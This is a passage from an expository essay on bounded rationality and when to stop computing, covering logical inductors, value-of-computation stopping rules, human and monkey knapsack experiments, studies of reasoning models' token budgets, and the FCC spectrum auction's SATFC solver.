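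The prices can become accurate long before a proof is available. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for a given input, but on input n that might take until day 2^n, which is about a billion days for input 30. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every large enough n, the reasoner still gives the claim about input n a probability close to 100% by day n.

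If this were false, the price of the nth claim on day n would keep falling below, say, 95 cents. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents of profit, and repeat. The waits would be enormous, but the trader would never risk more than $1 at a time, and the profits would grow without limit.

The reasoner also learns frequencies. Suppose no fast rule, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out distant places in π where 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. The price of "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 cents for digits that the reasoner can't yet compute.

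*Calibration* means that claims given a probability of 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. The criterion guarantees this in the long run if the share of true claims settles, which it may never do. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the claims in each group are all true or all false depending on whether one distant digit of π is even. Someone who can't predict the digits should give every claim 50%. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 claims are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated even though its probabilities were sensible.

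All these guarantees concern the long run, and there is no useful limit on how long that may be. You could set any prices for the first billion days and still meet the criterion, provided you set good ones afterwards. So someone who has to bet tomorrow on a particular digit can't use the criterion to decide what price to accept.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of logical uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, adds that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. Even so, the theory answers the objection that doubt about mathematics must be irrational, because it shows that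 a computable reasoner can have such doubts without letting any fast opponent profit from them indefinitely.

### Learning which bets to take

An agent could try to make decisions by using these prices to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) why this can fail. The agent would have to estimate what it would get from options it doesn't take, and those estimates can be impossible to get right.

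In one of their examples, option A pays 0.5 for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same situation, and 0 if it doesn't. No agent facing this choice can be logically omniscient and also always take the better option. If it knows that it will choose A, then B is worth 1, so it should choose B. If it knows that it will choose B, then B is worth 0, so it should choose A.

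Oesterheld and colleagues therefore judge an agent only by the rewards it receives over a long series of decisions. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and for each decision the agent makes a choice and estimates what it will earn. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are fast procedures that recommend an option and promise a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions:

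1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested that hypothesis by following its advice, and the total reward from those tests must fall further and further below what it promised.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a new, very distant binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. According to one hypothesis, the agent should bet and will earn 0.7 on average. When the agent tests this hypothesis by betting, it earns only about 0.5 on average. After 100 tests the total shortfall is about 20, so the agent can keep ignoring the hypothesis.

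Another hypothesis recommends the sure 0.6 and predicts a reward of exactly 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.6. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the agent must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can only do this by taking the sure option almost every time.

An agent can meet these conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, and the highest bidder pays its bid from its own account and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so one that bids too much soon runs out of funds. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. A hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, so it can always bid again later. But the combined allowance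 for all hypotheses in a single round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, which limits the losses from testing bad ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always gives a reward of at least a certain amount, and fast procedures can identify the option and the amount, the agent will receive at least that much on average. In the example with options A and B, it learns to take the sure 0.5. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

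This theory covers choices as well as beliefs, but its guarantees also hold only in the limit, so the agent might take the bet on π many times before it learns not to. Oesterheld and colleagues say that we cannot in practice use any theory to decide what odds to accept from a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality applies to an agent with a fixed machine and a deadline, but finding the program that meets that standard is usually hard. An agent that meets the conditions of Oesterheld and colleagues is much easier to construct, though it may behave badly for a long time at first.

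### Choosing a number in practice

People who need a probability today can still use some of these ideas by starting from how often similar claims are true, adjusting for any partial results, and later checking how accurate their probabilities were.

The set of similar claims is called a *reference class*, and the choice of class can change the answer. Aaronson gives the example of whether 432,150 is composite. About 92% of numbers of that size are composite, but all of those that end in 0 are. A good rule is to choose the narrowest class that you can see the question belongs to and for which you know enough cases to estimate a frequency.

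Suppose a firm wants to know whether any load within a van's weight limit is worth at least £5,000. It has exact answers to 200 earlier problems with similar numbers of boxes and similarly tight limits. The target could be met in 60 of them, so the starting probability is 30%.

Next, the firm runs local search for ten minutes and doesn't find a good enough load. In the earlier problems, ten minutes of local search found one in 45 of the 60 cases where one existed. It failed in the other 15 and in all 140 cases where none existed. The probability that a good enough load exists therefore falls to 15/155, or about 10%.

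Some partial results settle the question. If the best load is worth less than £5,000 even when boxes can be cut up, the probability that whole boxes can reach £5,000 is zero. Repeating a search from the same starting points adds no information because it will give the same result, just as repeating the Miller–Rabin test with the same base does.

The earlier cases may also be unrepresentative. Suppose the firm tried 300 problems and its solver finished only 200, 60 of which had the answer yes. The answers to the other 100 could be all no or all yes, so the true share of yes-answers could be anywhere from 20% (60/300) to 53% (160/300). If the new problem looks more like the unfinished ones, 30% may be a poor starting estimate.

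To check calibration, the firm can write down each probability before it learns the answer, then group the claims by probability. Out of 40 claims it considered 80% likely, about 32 should be true. If the claims are independent and 80% is right, 26 or fewer will be true only about 2% of the time, so a result that low suggests overconfidence. But if the 40 claims all depend on the same four facts, the record provides only about as much evidence as four independent results.

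Good calibration is not enough. If half of a firm's problems have the answer yes, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the firm tell which problems those are. People can also improve their calibration dishonestly by giving 80% to claims they know are true, to make up for mistakes elsewhere. It therefore helps to score each probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A claim given 80% scores 0.04 if true and 0.64 if false, and lower is better. You minimize your expected score by stating the probability you believe.

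The record can be scored only against answers, which may arrive late or never for intractable questions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities are unbiased in the long run on any series of claims where a fast procedure can determine whether each claim is true before the next forecast is due. A firm can get some of this feedback by picking one van problem in twenty at random and letting the solver run on it over the weekend. If it checked only the problems that looked easy, it would learn nothing about its judgement on the hard ones. Problems still unsolved on Monday should stay in the record, so that the firm can see how each possible answer would affect its score.

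## Deciding how long to compute before acting

A firm can run its solver on a van-loading problem over the weekend to check its forecasts, but the van leaves on Friday, so someone has to decide when to stop searching for a better load and start packing. One way is to compare the likely improvement from more computation with the time and other resources it will take.

### What a computation is worth

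Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, developed this idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s by treating each computation as an action with its own costs and benefits. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision from a further computation, less what that computation costs. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives a version of Russell and Wefald's formula for a single step:

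value of the next step = E[V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) | s_t] − κ.

Here s_t is the agent's state after t steps of thinking, and V(s_t) is the expected utility of stopping there and taking the option that looks best. κ is the utility lost by taking one more step, and E is the average over everything that step might reveal, given what the agent knows now. If the result is positive, the step is worth taking.

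Suppose a loader can take only one of two loads, and thinks A is worth £500 and B about £480. Adding up a long packing list would give B's exact value. If the total is equally likely to be £440 or £520, there is a 50% chance that the loader will switch to B and gain £20, so the addition is worth £10 on average, less the cost of doing it. But if the total can only be £470 or £490, the loader will take A either way. The addition would make the loader's estimate of B more accurate, but it isn't worth any time because it can't change the choice.

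A check can also be valuable when it reveals bad news. Suppose the loader checks A instead, and A is equally likely to be worth £460 or £540. If A is worth £460, the loader switches to B and gets £480. That is £20 less than the loader expected at the start but £20 more than A would have brought. There is a 50% chance of this £20 gain, so this check is also worth £10 before its cost.

A computation might change your choice about whether to keep computing. For example, finding a tighter upper bound on the best possible load may save you an hour of searching for a better load, even though it doesn't improve the one you have.

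Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) show in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* why this differs from the usual value of information. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and its combination has 40 binary digits. You learn nothing about the secret from the first 20 digits of the combination, so on the usual calculation they are worthless. But knowing them reduces the number of combinations to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. At a million tries a second, you could open the safe in about a second instead of up to 13 days.

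### Judging each step as if it were the last

The formula looks only one step ahead. This keeps the calculation short, but it can make an agent stop too early.

In another example from Halpern and colleagues, someone has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, and loses a little for each clue they take in. Suppose a right guess earns you £100, each clue is a report that points to the right digit 70% of the time, and working through a report takes £2 worth of your time. You have read one report, which points to 1.

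A second report can't help by itself. If it is also 1, you will still guess 1. If it is 0, the two reports cancel out and 1 is still as good a guess as 0. Under the one-step rule, the second report is therefore worth −£2, so you stop with a 70% chance of being right.

But if the second and third reports both say 0, you should switch. Reading three reports and going with the majority gives a 78.4% chance of being right. The two extra reports add £8.40 to the expected payoff and cost at most £4. (They cost £2.84 on average if you skip the third report whenever the first two agree.)

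The loss can be much larger. Halpern and colleagues also describe a game that pays 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100, where a helper truthfully answers seven yes-or-no questions. The player can always find the number by halving the possibilities with each question. If each question costs 3, the first raises the expected payoff only from 1 to 2, so the one-step rule rejects it and the player gets 1 on average. Asking all seven costs 21 and leaves 79.

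The shortcut works well when each step adds less than the one before, because once a step isn't worth the time it takes, no later step will be either. It fails when nothing improves until several steps are done. A partial remedy is to value a group of steps as one, as with the second and third reports. Checking every possible plan would take too long, since even ten computations can be done in 3.6 million orders. Deciding what to compute is also a computation, which raises the regress problem again, so the estimate has to be quick compared with the work it might save.

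### Always having an answer ready

An *anytime algorithm* makes it easier to stop computing, because it has a usable answer whenever you interrupt it, and that answer tends to improve with time. Local search is an anytime algorithm because it always has a workable load, but Christofides's method for tours is not, since it produces no tour until its last step.

A *performance profile* records the expected quality of an algorithm's answer against running time. A firm can make one by running the algorithm on past problems and noting the quality at regular intervals. Suppose that a firm does this for its van problems, where the upper bound on the load is typically £5,000 and each minute of delay costs £20:

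| Minutes of search | Average load as a share of the bound | Average value | Value less cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | £4,500 | £4,480 |
| 2 | 94% | £4,700 | £4,660 |
| 4 | 96.5% | £4,825 | £4,745 |
| 8 | 98% | £4,900 | £4,740 |
| 16 | 98.7% | £4,935 | £4,615 |

Four minutes is the best of these times, because continuing to eight would add £75 to the value of the average load but cost another £80 in delay. If delay cost nothing until the van had to leave, the firm should search until then.

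The firm can start from the average and adjust for how the current search is going. Suppose that after four minutes the best load is worth only 91% of the bound. The firm should look at past searches that were also at about 91% by then. If they usually reached 95% by the eighth minute, another four minutes would add about £200 to the load's value at a cost of £80, so the firm should continue. If they usually stayed at 91%, it should stop or restart from a different load.

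### Stopping on the ten-item knapsack

Sahni's method, applied to the ten-item knapsack problem, shows how to make this decision without a profile. The method takes every starting set of k items and fills the remaining space greedily. Suppose the time needed to try each starting set is worth 0.1 points of value. Allowing fractions of items gave an upper bound of 380, so further search can gain at most 380 minus the best value so far.

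| k | Cost of this stage | Most it could gain | Value found | Value less total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 322 | 321.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 58 | 367 | 365.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 13 | 372 | 366.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 375 | 357.4 |

Moving from k = 1 to k = 2 loses 4.5 to the extra computation and could gain at most 13. The bound alone doesn't settle whether this is worthwhile. If the agent thinks every whole number from 0 to 13 is equally likely, it expects to gain 6.5 and should go on. If it expects to gain less than 4.5, it should stop at 367.

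Moving from k = 2 to k = 3 loses 12 and could gain at most 8, so it can't be worthwhile, regardless of what the agent expects. The agent should stop at 372, even though it doesn't know that the optimum is 375.

This rules out running the whole stage, but not trying a few of its 120 starting sets. Trying one set subtracts 0.1 points and could add at most 8, so it is worth trying only if its chance of success is at least 1 in 80. In fact, only one of the 120 sets leads to a better load, and it adds 3 points. A set picked at random therefore adds 0.025 points on average, a quarter of the 0.1 points lost by trying it.

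Whether the last stage is worth running depends on the value of a point relative to the cost of computing. If a point were worth 10, the last stage would cost 12 and could gain up to 80, and finding the best set would actually gain 30. The same search on the same items can therefore be wasteful for a parcel firm but sensible for someone packing a spacecraft.

### Prime, not prime or pass

In Halpern and Pass's one-person game, the player either says whether a number is prime or passes, so the player can choose whether to compute and can also decline to answer. In the first version that Halpern, Pass and Seeman describe, a right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. They expect many people without a computer to pass on all but simple numbers. A player could also run a quick method that is usually right, and pass if it gives no answer within a short time.

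Whether passing is sensible depends on how the number is chosen. Suppose it is chosen at random from the numbers below 2^40, the limit in one of their examples. About 3.7% of those numbers are prime, so someone who says "not prime" without checking wins about $925 on average. Passing gives a higher average payoff only when the chance of being right is below 50.05%. A player who can't afford to lose $1,000 might still pass, but the effort of checking doesn't explain that choice.

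A computation can be informative without improving the decision. Suppose the player in this game checks whether the random number divides by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This settles about 77% of cases. But a number that survives still has only about a 16% chance of being prime, so the best answer is "not prime" whatever the result, and the check adds nothing to the $925. Even a method that was always right would add only $75.

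Now suppose someone picks a prime half the time and a random composite number the other half. Guessing without calculation wins nothing on average, so a player who can't calculate should pass and take $1. The same four divisions take no more work than before, but here they change the player's answer. They identify about 80% of the composite numbers, and any number left has about an 83% chance of being prime. A player who answers accordingly wins about $800 on average.

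In the formal version, a right answer earns 10 and passing earns 1, but the player loses 10 if the program takes more than 2^20 (about a million) steps. Suppose a program is always right but has only a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Running it to the end earns 6.67 on average, because the penalty for a late answer cancels the reward. If it instead passes just before the deadline when it has no answer, the average rises to 7.

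### How sensible stopping can divide people

Halpern and colleagues use the effort of taking in evidence to explain why first impressions matter so much. Someone who has seen enough evidence to be fairly sure gains little from more, so they stop, and what they saw first determines what they believe.

Stopping once you are sure enough can leave two people with opposite beliefs. Suppose two jurors are presented with the same items of evidence, each of which points the right way 70% of the time, and each juror stops listening once at least 90% sure. The first juror starts out thinking innocence twice as likely as guilt, and the second has no leaning. The first two items point to innocence. The first juror is now 92% sure of innocence and stops listening, while the second is only 84% sure and keeps listening. The next five items point to guilt, and the second juror ends up 93% sure of it. If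 the first juror had listened to all seven, both would have thought guilt much more likely than innocence.

The model shows that limited attention could produce such disagreements, but not that it explains real ones, since people may also distrust each other's evidence or want different conclusions to be true.

### Twenty people and eight knapsacks

Murawski and Bossaerts studied how people use their time when a problem is hard and nobody tells them when they have solved it. Twenty people tried eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt (five, according to a later account by Bossaerts and colleagues). A screen showed the total weight and value of the chosen items, and participants could add and remove items freely. They earned up to $4 an attempt, in proportion to the value of the set they submitted.

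Their success rate of 37.4% reflects a systematic search. They tried an average of 14 different sets per attempt, out of about 1,400 possible full knapsacks, and random search would have found the optimum only about 10% of the time.

But participants kept searching past the point where the formula seems to recommend stopping. The average gain from each further step soon fell to zero, and they spent most of their search time after that. They had some reason to finish early, since they used the full time in only 12 of 320 attempts. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that this contradicts the economic principle that people work only until the added effort outweighs the added gain. They say that settling for a good enough value doesn't explain it either, because people who had reached their target should have stopped.

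The conclusion is plausible, but the averages don't establish it. In a knapsack problem, as with the reports and the guessing game, you may have to try several changes that bring no gain before you find one that does. A long search without improvement can therefore be a reasonable gamble that failed. People may also have enjoyed solving the puzzles or hated giving up. But if they cared only about money, little was at stake. Pay was proportional to value, so the average set, at 97.4% of the optimum, earned about $3.90, and the best set earned $4.00.

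Participants struggled partly because they couldn't see how close they were to the best solution. With an upper bound, like the 380 in the ten-item problem, they would have known the most they could still gain. Even people who found the best set may not have realised it, because 31.2% of them failed to find it on their second attempt at the same problem. Murawski and Bossaerts take this as a sign that most people who found the solution were unaware of it, but the figure doesn't support so strong a claim, since more than two-thirds found it again.

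Longer attempts at the knapsack problem ended with somewhat more valuable sets but were no more likely to end with the best one. People rarely removed items they had put in early, and how far their first full knapsack was from the best set strongly predicted how far from it they finished. So a person who has stopped making progress may do better to empty the knapsack and start again than to keep working on the same set.

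People also searched in different places. Each person looked at an average of 3.6% of the possible sets, but the twenty together covered 42.1%. On every problem, at least one of them found the best set quickly. For a firm with several employees, short independent searches may therefore be a better use of time than one long search.

Bossaerts and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the smallest k for which Sahni's method finds the best set, which was 0 for the easiest problems and 4 for the hardest. People put more effort into the harder problems, but their success rate still fell from about 77% on the easiest to about 7% on the hardest. It isn't clear how people recognised the harder problems, because nobody can calculate k without knowing the solution.

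Oddly, the average value of the sets was higher on the problems that fewer people solved. One possible reason is that some hard problems have many sets worth almost as much as the best one, so a good set is easy to find but the best is hard to identify. Extra effort on such a problem looks less wasted if you count the value of the sets rather than the number of solutions. With only eight problems, the pattern could be partly due to chance.

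### Two monkeys and a limit on juice

Animals also spend longer on harder combinations. Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, trained two rhesus monkeys to associate pictures with amounts of juice between 0.1 and 0.7 ml. In each trial, a monkey saw five pictures on a touchscreen and had five seconds to choose some of them, without being able to undo a choice. If the chosen amounts added up to at most 0.8 ml, the monkey got all that juice. Otherwise, it got nothing and had to wait an extra four seconds.

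Taking the largest item first can fail in this task. If the pictures stand for 0.6, 0.45, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25 ml, starting with 0.6 leaves no room for anything else, while 0.45 and 0.35 add up to exactly the 0.8 ml limit. The monkeys beat random choice on nearly all of the 462 possible combinations of five pictures, but they did worse on combinations that take more computation to solve.

Hong and Stauffer classified each solution by whether it resembled the result of a simple method, which considers one item at a time, or a more complex method, which compares combinations. On the same five pictures, the monkeys took longer before their first touch when their solution matched a complex method, but made the remaining choices faster. This suggests they worked out the combination before they started to choose.

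It is weaker evidence that the monkeys weighed the benefits of more thought against the time it took. A complex method takes longer whether or not the animal has judged it worthwhile. The pictures also stayed on the screen for five seconds however fast the monkey chose, so choosing faster didn't bring the juice sooner. To test how the monkeys value time, researchers would have to vary how much they lost by delaying and see whether they changed their methods.

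### Do AI models ration their thinking?

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in these steps is a rough measure of how much the model has computed. Several papers from 2026 examine whether models use this computation where it helps most.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at the start, and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could skip questions or answer them in any order. This is a kind of knapsack problem in which the budget is the weight limit, the points are the values, and the tokens needed for each question are the weights. The model has to estimate the weights.

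The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. Later questions got fewer tokens, especially in longer exams. The correlation between position and tokens was −0.17 with five questions and −0.48 with twenty. A question's point value hardly mattered. The five smaller models seriously attempted 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones.

To find out which questions were worth attempting, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately with a budget of about 41,000 tokens. In the ten-question exams, the questions the models worked on matched those with the most points per token no better than chance. On average, a model spent 32% of its tokens on questions it had failed even with the large budget.

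Some of that 32% was unavoidable, because a model can't always predict that it will fail, and a reasonable attempt can end in failure. Ignoring how many points each question was worth is harder to defend, since the model had that information. When easy questions were worth the most, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower with the hard ones first than with the easy ones first.

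Telling the models to plan their use of the budget made them spread it over more questions, but didn't make them favour the valuable ones. Fan and colleagues also tried a fixed rule, splitting the budget equally and asking each question separately. With this rule, all seven models scored higher on the twenty-question exams, by an average of 5 points. On five-question exams, the models did 2.6 points better with the shared budget. Asking questions separately also prevents them from interfering with one another, so better rationing may explain only part of the gain on long exams.

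Wang compared how long people and models spent on failed attempts. The main test used visual puzzles that require working out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. People made about 4,100 attempts, and six reasoning models each tried every puzzle once. The models tended to reason at greater length on puzzles that took people longer. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models wrote more when they failed.

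When Wang analysed both groups together, the ratio of the length of successful attempts to that of failed ones was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 in natural logarithms, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). One explanation is that people give up when they stop expecting progress, while models carry on. But some people persisted. Among people's failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79.

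The pattern was similar for questions about everyday physical and social situations, but less clear for questions about logical relations. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts at the logical questions were longer in both, and each model made only five to eight mistakes on these questions. The models also got most of the visual puzzles wrong, so the result may not apply to stronger models. Long failures don't prove that a model should have stopped, because the same tendency to keep going may have produced some of its successes.

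Models may contain better information about when to stop reasoning than their usual behaviour suggests. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the correct solutions to mathematics problems they examined continued after the right answer first appeared. In one case, the model reached the answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

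Those extra tokens may have been worth writing at the time. A student who checks a right answer has wasted time only in hindsight, because the check might have found a mistake. Huang and colleagues knew the first answer was right because they had the answer key.

Their experiments with a different way of generating text are better evidence. Normally, a model chooses each token partly at random and follows a single line of reasoning. Huang and colleagues instead kept several partial solutions, repeatedly extending them and selecting the ones the model gave the highest average probability per token. On 100 problems, one model's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% while the average length of its solutions fell from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. When an option to end the reasoning appeared in this search, the model usually ranked it first. But the search takes extra computation because it also generates the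 solutions it discards.

To avoid that cost, they trained models on solutions found by a similar search. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the training cut Qwen3-8B's average use from 5,640 tokens per problem to 3,015, and its accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. On two harder sets it also used about half as many tokens, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.6% and from 46.6% to 45.4%. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake costs. At 10p per thousand tokens, the trained model saves about 83p a problem on the first of the harder sets and loses 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, so it is the better choice if avoiding a mistake is worth less than about £118.

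Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, separated deciding what to compute from computing it. In their system, a language model acts as the controller. It reviews the work so far, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use, and then assigns the work or stops. It makes this judgement in words rather than with a formula. They compared the system with a simpler agent that chose each action in a single call to the model, using three models on four sets of tasks.

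With the largest budgets, using the separate controller raised scores in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the tasks. But the controller's own calls counted towards the budget, so with smaller budgets using it could lower the score. On a task of rebuilding computer programs, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it when the limit was 400 calls. With 1,200 calls, it scored 67.2% with the controller and 65.3% without.

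The results don't show how much of the gain came from better decisions about stopping. The controller also changed what the agent remembered and which earlier work it reused, and often used more computation. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the simpler agent used about 18% of its 1,200 calls on the programming task, while the controller used nearly all of them across the models tested.

A model can write too much within one line of reasoning and still give up too early on checking its work or trying another approach. Wang finds that failed attempts run long, and Huang and colleagues find that models produce many tokens after reaching the right answer. Dahal and colleagues' simpler agent, however, often stopped with most of its budget unused. These findings seem to conflict, but they can all be true because they concern different decisions. In Fan and colleagues' exams, the same model spent too much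 on the early questions and nothing on some of the later ones.

Huang and colleagues' claim that models implicitly know when to stop is in similar tension with Fan and colleagues' finding that models waste effort on questions they can't answer. Huang and colleagues' evidence is mainly about recognising that you have a good answer. Rationing an exam budget also requires recognising that you won't find one, which is a different skill.

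Wang proposes an experiment that would measure the value of further computation more directly. Researchers would randomly assign different token budgets to repeated attempts by the same model at the same question, and ask for an answer when the budget ran out. This would give a performance profile for each question. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, long failures could result from a policy that works on average. If accuracy levelled off at 3,000 tokens, any further tokens would be wasted, even if the reasoning looked promising.

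## Preparing for a missing answer and checking other people's answers

A loader who has to stop searching can use the best load found so far, but a yes-or-no question has no partial answer. If the solver runs out of time without returning yes or no, someone still has to act, so it helps to decide beforehand whether to treat a missing answer as a yes or a no.

### Choosing a default

Suppose a customer asks whether a firm can add a parcel to tomorrow's van, and the firm has one minute to work out whether everything still fits. If it says yes and the parcel doesn't fit, the firm has to pay a courier £200. If it says no and the parcel would have fitted, the firm loses £20 of profit.

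Let p be the probability that the true answer is yes, given that the solver ran out of time. Treating the case as a yes has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_yes, where C_yes is the cost of a wrong yes. Treating it as a no has an expected cost of p × C_no, where C_no is the cost of a wrong no. So yes is the cheaper default when

p > C_yes / (C_yes + C_no).

For the parcel, the threshold is 200/220, or about 91%.

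The value of p should come from unsettled cases, since it may differ from the value for all cases. Suppose that out of 100 past requests, 95 parcels fitted and 5 didn't. The solver found a packing for 90 of the 95 and proved that none existed for 3 of the 5. Of the seven requests it couldn't settle, five fitted, so p is 71%. A firm with no solver should accept every request, since 95% is above the threshold. But a firm whose solver has run out of time should refuse, because accepting costs £57 on average and refusing costs £14.

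If one mistake is far worse than the other, a rough estimate of p, the probability that the answer is yes, will do. Suppose an engineer can't confirm in time that a bridge will hold an unusually heavy lorry. A wrong yes might cost £50 million, while a wrong no might cost £500 for a detour. The lorry should cross only if the engineer is more than 99.999% sure the bridge will hold.

People who know the default can also exploit it. If a regulator approves any application in which its staff find no fault within 30 days, applicants gain by making their applications hard to read. This is a reason to set the default against whoever can make the question harder.

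### Fitting television stations into fewer channels

In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to choose such a default for an auction to move part of the radio spectrum from television to wireless internet. *Deep Optimization For Spectrum Repacking*, written by the researchers who built the software for checking channels, reports that the sale of licences raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters for giving up theirs. After other costs, such as moving the remaining stations to new channels, the government kept more than $7 billion.

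No station had to sell. The law guaranteed any station that stayed on air a channel without harmful interference, though not necessarily its old one. The FCC therefore bought licences through a *reverse auction*, in which the prices fall:

1. Each station gets an offer for its licence and can accept it or stay on air.
2. Before lowering a station's offer, the software checks whether that station could still fit into the remaining channels along with every station that has chosen to stay on air.
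3. If it could, the offer falls, and the station chooses again.
4. If it couldn't, the offer stops falling and the government pays the last price the station accepted.

The check in step 2 is an NP-complete problem. In *Solving the Station Repacking Problem* (2016), Fréchette, Newman and Leyton-Brown expected hundreds of thousands of these checks, but the figure in the later account is tens of thousands. Each check depended on the results of earlier ones, so the software had to do them in order. The researchers tested their solver, SATFC, with a limit of one minute per check.

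### How SATFC worked

The quickest check leaves every station on its current channel and looks for a free one for the new station. In the researchers' simulations, this settled more than 97% of cases in the UHF band, where the hard cases arise. But the check can miss an arrangement that has room for every station. Suppose there are two channels, with station A on one and station B on the other, and the new station would interfere with either, so neither channel is free. If A and B are too far apart to interfere, they can share one channel and leave the other for the new station.

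SATFC translated the remaining cases into satisfiability problems. Each basic statement had the form "station s is on channel c". The clauses required every station to have a channel and ruled out every pair of assignments that would interfere. A problem that included all the stations had 73,187 statements and about 2.9 million clauses.

SATFC ran eight solvers at once on an ordinary eight-core computer. The researchers built them from two kinds of program. *Complete search* rules out possibilities until it finds an arrangement or proves that none exists, while *local search* can find an arrangement but cannot prove that none exists. This limitation mattered little, because about 99% of the test cases that Fréchette and colleagues could settle had the answer yes.

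Each check added one station to a group that already had a workable arrangement, so SATFC could reuse that arrangement. It could keep distant stations where they were and rearrange only the new station's neighbours. In an earlier version, this settled 78.5% of the harder test cases within a tenth of a second. SATFC could also start a local search from the old arrangement.

SATFC could not store an answer for every possible group of stations, because 2,990 stations form about 10^900 groups. Even after hundreds of simulated auctions, the same group rarely came up twice. But if a group fits, every smaller group within it also fits, and if a group doesn't fit, adding stations won't help. One stored answer could therefore settle many other cases. The store should contain only settled cases, because if SATFC had stored an unsettled group as "does not fit", it would then have rejected every larger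 group that contained it.

The researchers used a tuning program to make most of the design choices. SATFC had 191 adjustable settings, including which kind of search to use and how to simplify a problem first. The tuning program tried different combinations on problems from the FCC's simulations. It added solvers one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the existing set. A solver that was poor on average could still be chosen if it solved problems the others could not.

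On 10,000 of the harder cases from new simulations, SATFC settled 87.7% in under a second and 96.0% within a minute. The best of 20 ready-made satisfiability solvers settled 80.0% within a minute, and running all 20 together raised this only to 81.6%. Fréchette and colleagues reported 99.6% for an earlier version on an earlier set of cases, so the figure depends a good deal on which cases are tested. The share settled in the real auction may have been different.

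### Why an unsettled case counted as "does not fit"

Fréchette and colleagues call it "terrible" to conclude wrongly that a station fits. The FCC might lower its offer, and the station might choose to stay on air when there is no channel to give it. A wrong "does not fit" only stops the price from falling, so the FCC pays the station more than necessary. That could cost the government millions of dollars, but it wouldn't break the guarantee to the stations. The FCC therefore treated every unsettled case as "does not fit".

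Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong "fits" would have cost $1 billion and a wrong "does not fit" $2 million. The threshold is then 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%. Of the test cases that SATFC settled, 98.7% fitted. If the unsettled cases were similar, treating them as "fits" would have cost about $12.6 million each on average, compared with about $2 million for "does not fit". "Does not fit" would therefore have been the better default, even though it would have been wrong in nearly every case.

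Because of this default, the government had to pay for every arrangement the solver failed to find. The researchers simulated 20 national auctions with each of four checkers to estimate how much this would cost:

| Checker | Share of all checks settled | Payments to stations, compared with SATFC | Extra payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.90% | – | – |
| PicoSAT, a ready-made satisfiability solver | 99.77% | 1.5 times as much | $0.99 billion |
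| Gurobi, a general optimisation program | 99.74% | 2.2 times as much | $2.39 billion |
| The quick check only | 98.03% | 3.6 times as much | $5.11 billion |

PicoSAT and Gurobi settled almost the same share of checks, but the extra payments with Gurobi were $1.4 billion higher. The cost evidently depends on which checks a solver fails to settle. A failure is presumably most expensive when the offer to a large station is still high.

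The ratios imply that SATFC's simulated auctions cost about $2 billion, a fifth of what the government actually paid. The simulations also relied on a model of what each licence was worth to its owner. They are good evidence that a better solver saves a lot of money, but not good evidence of how much SATFC saved in the real auction.

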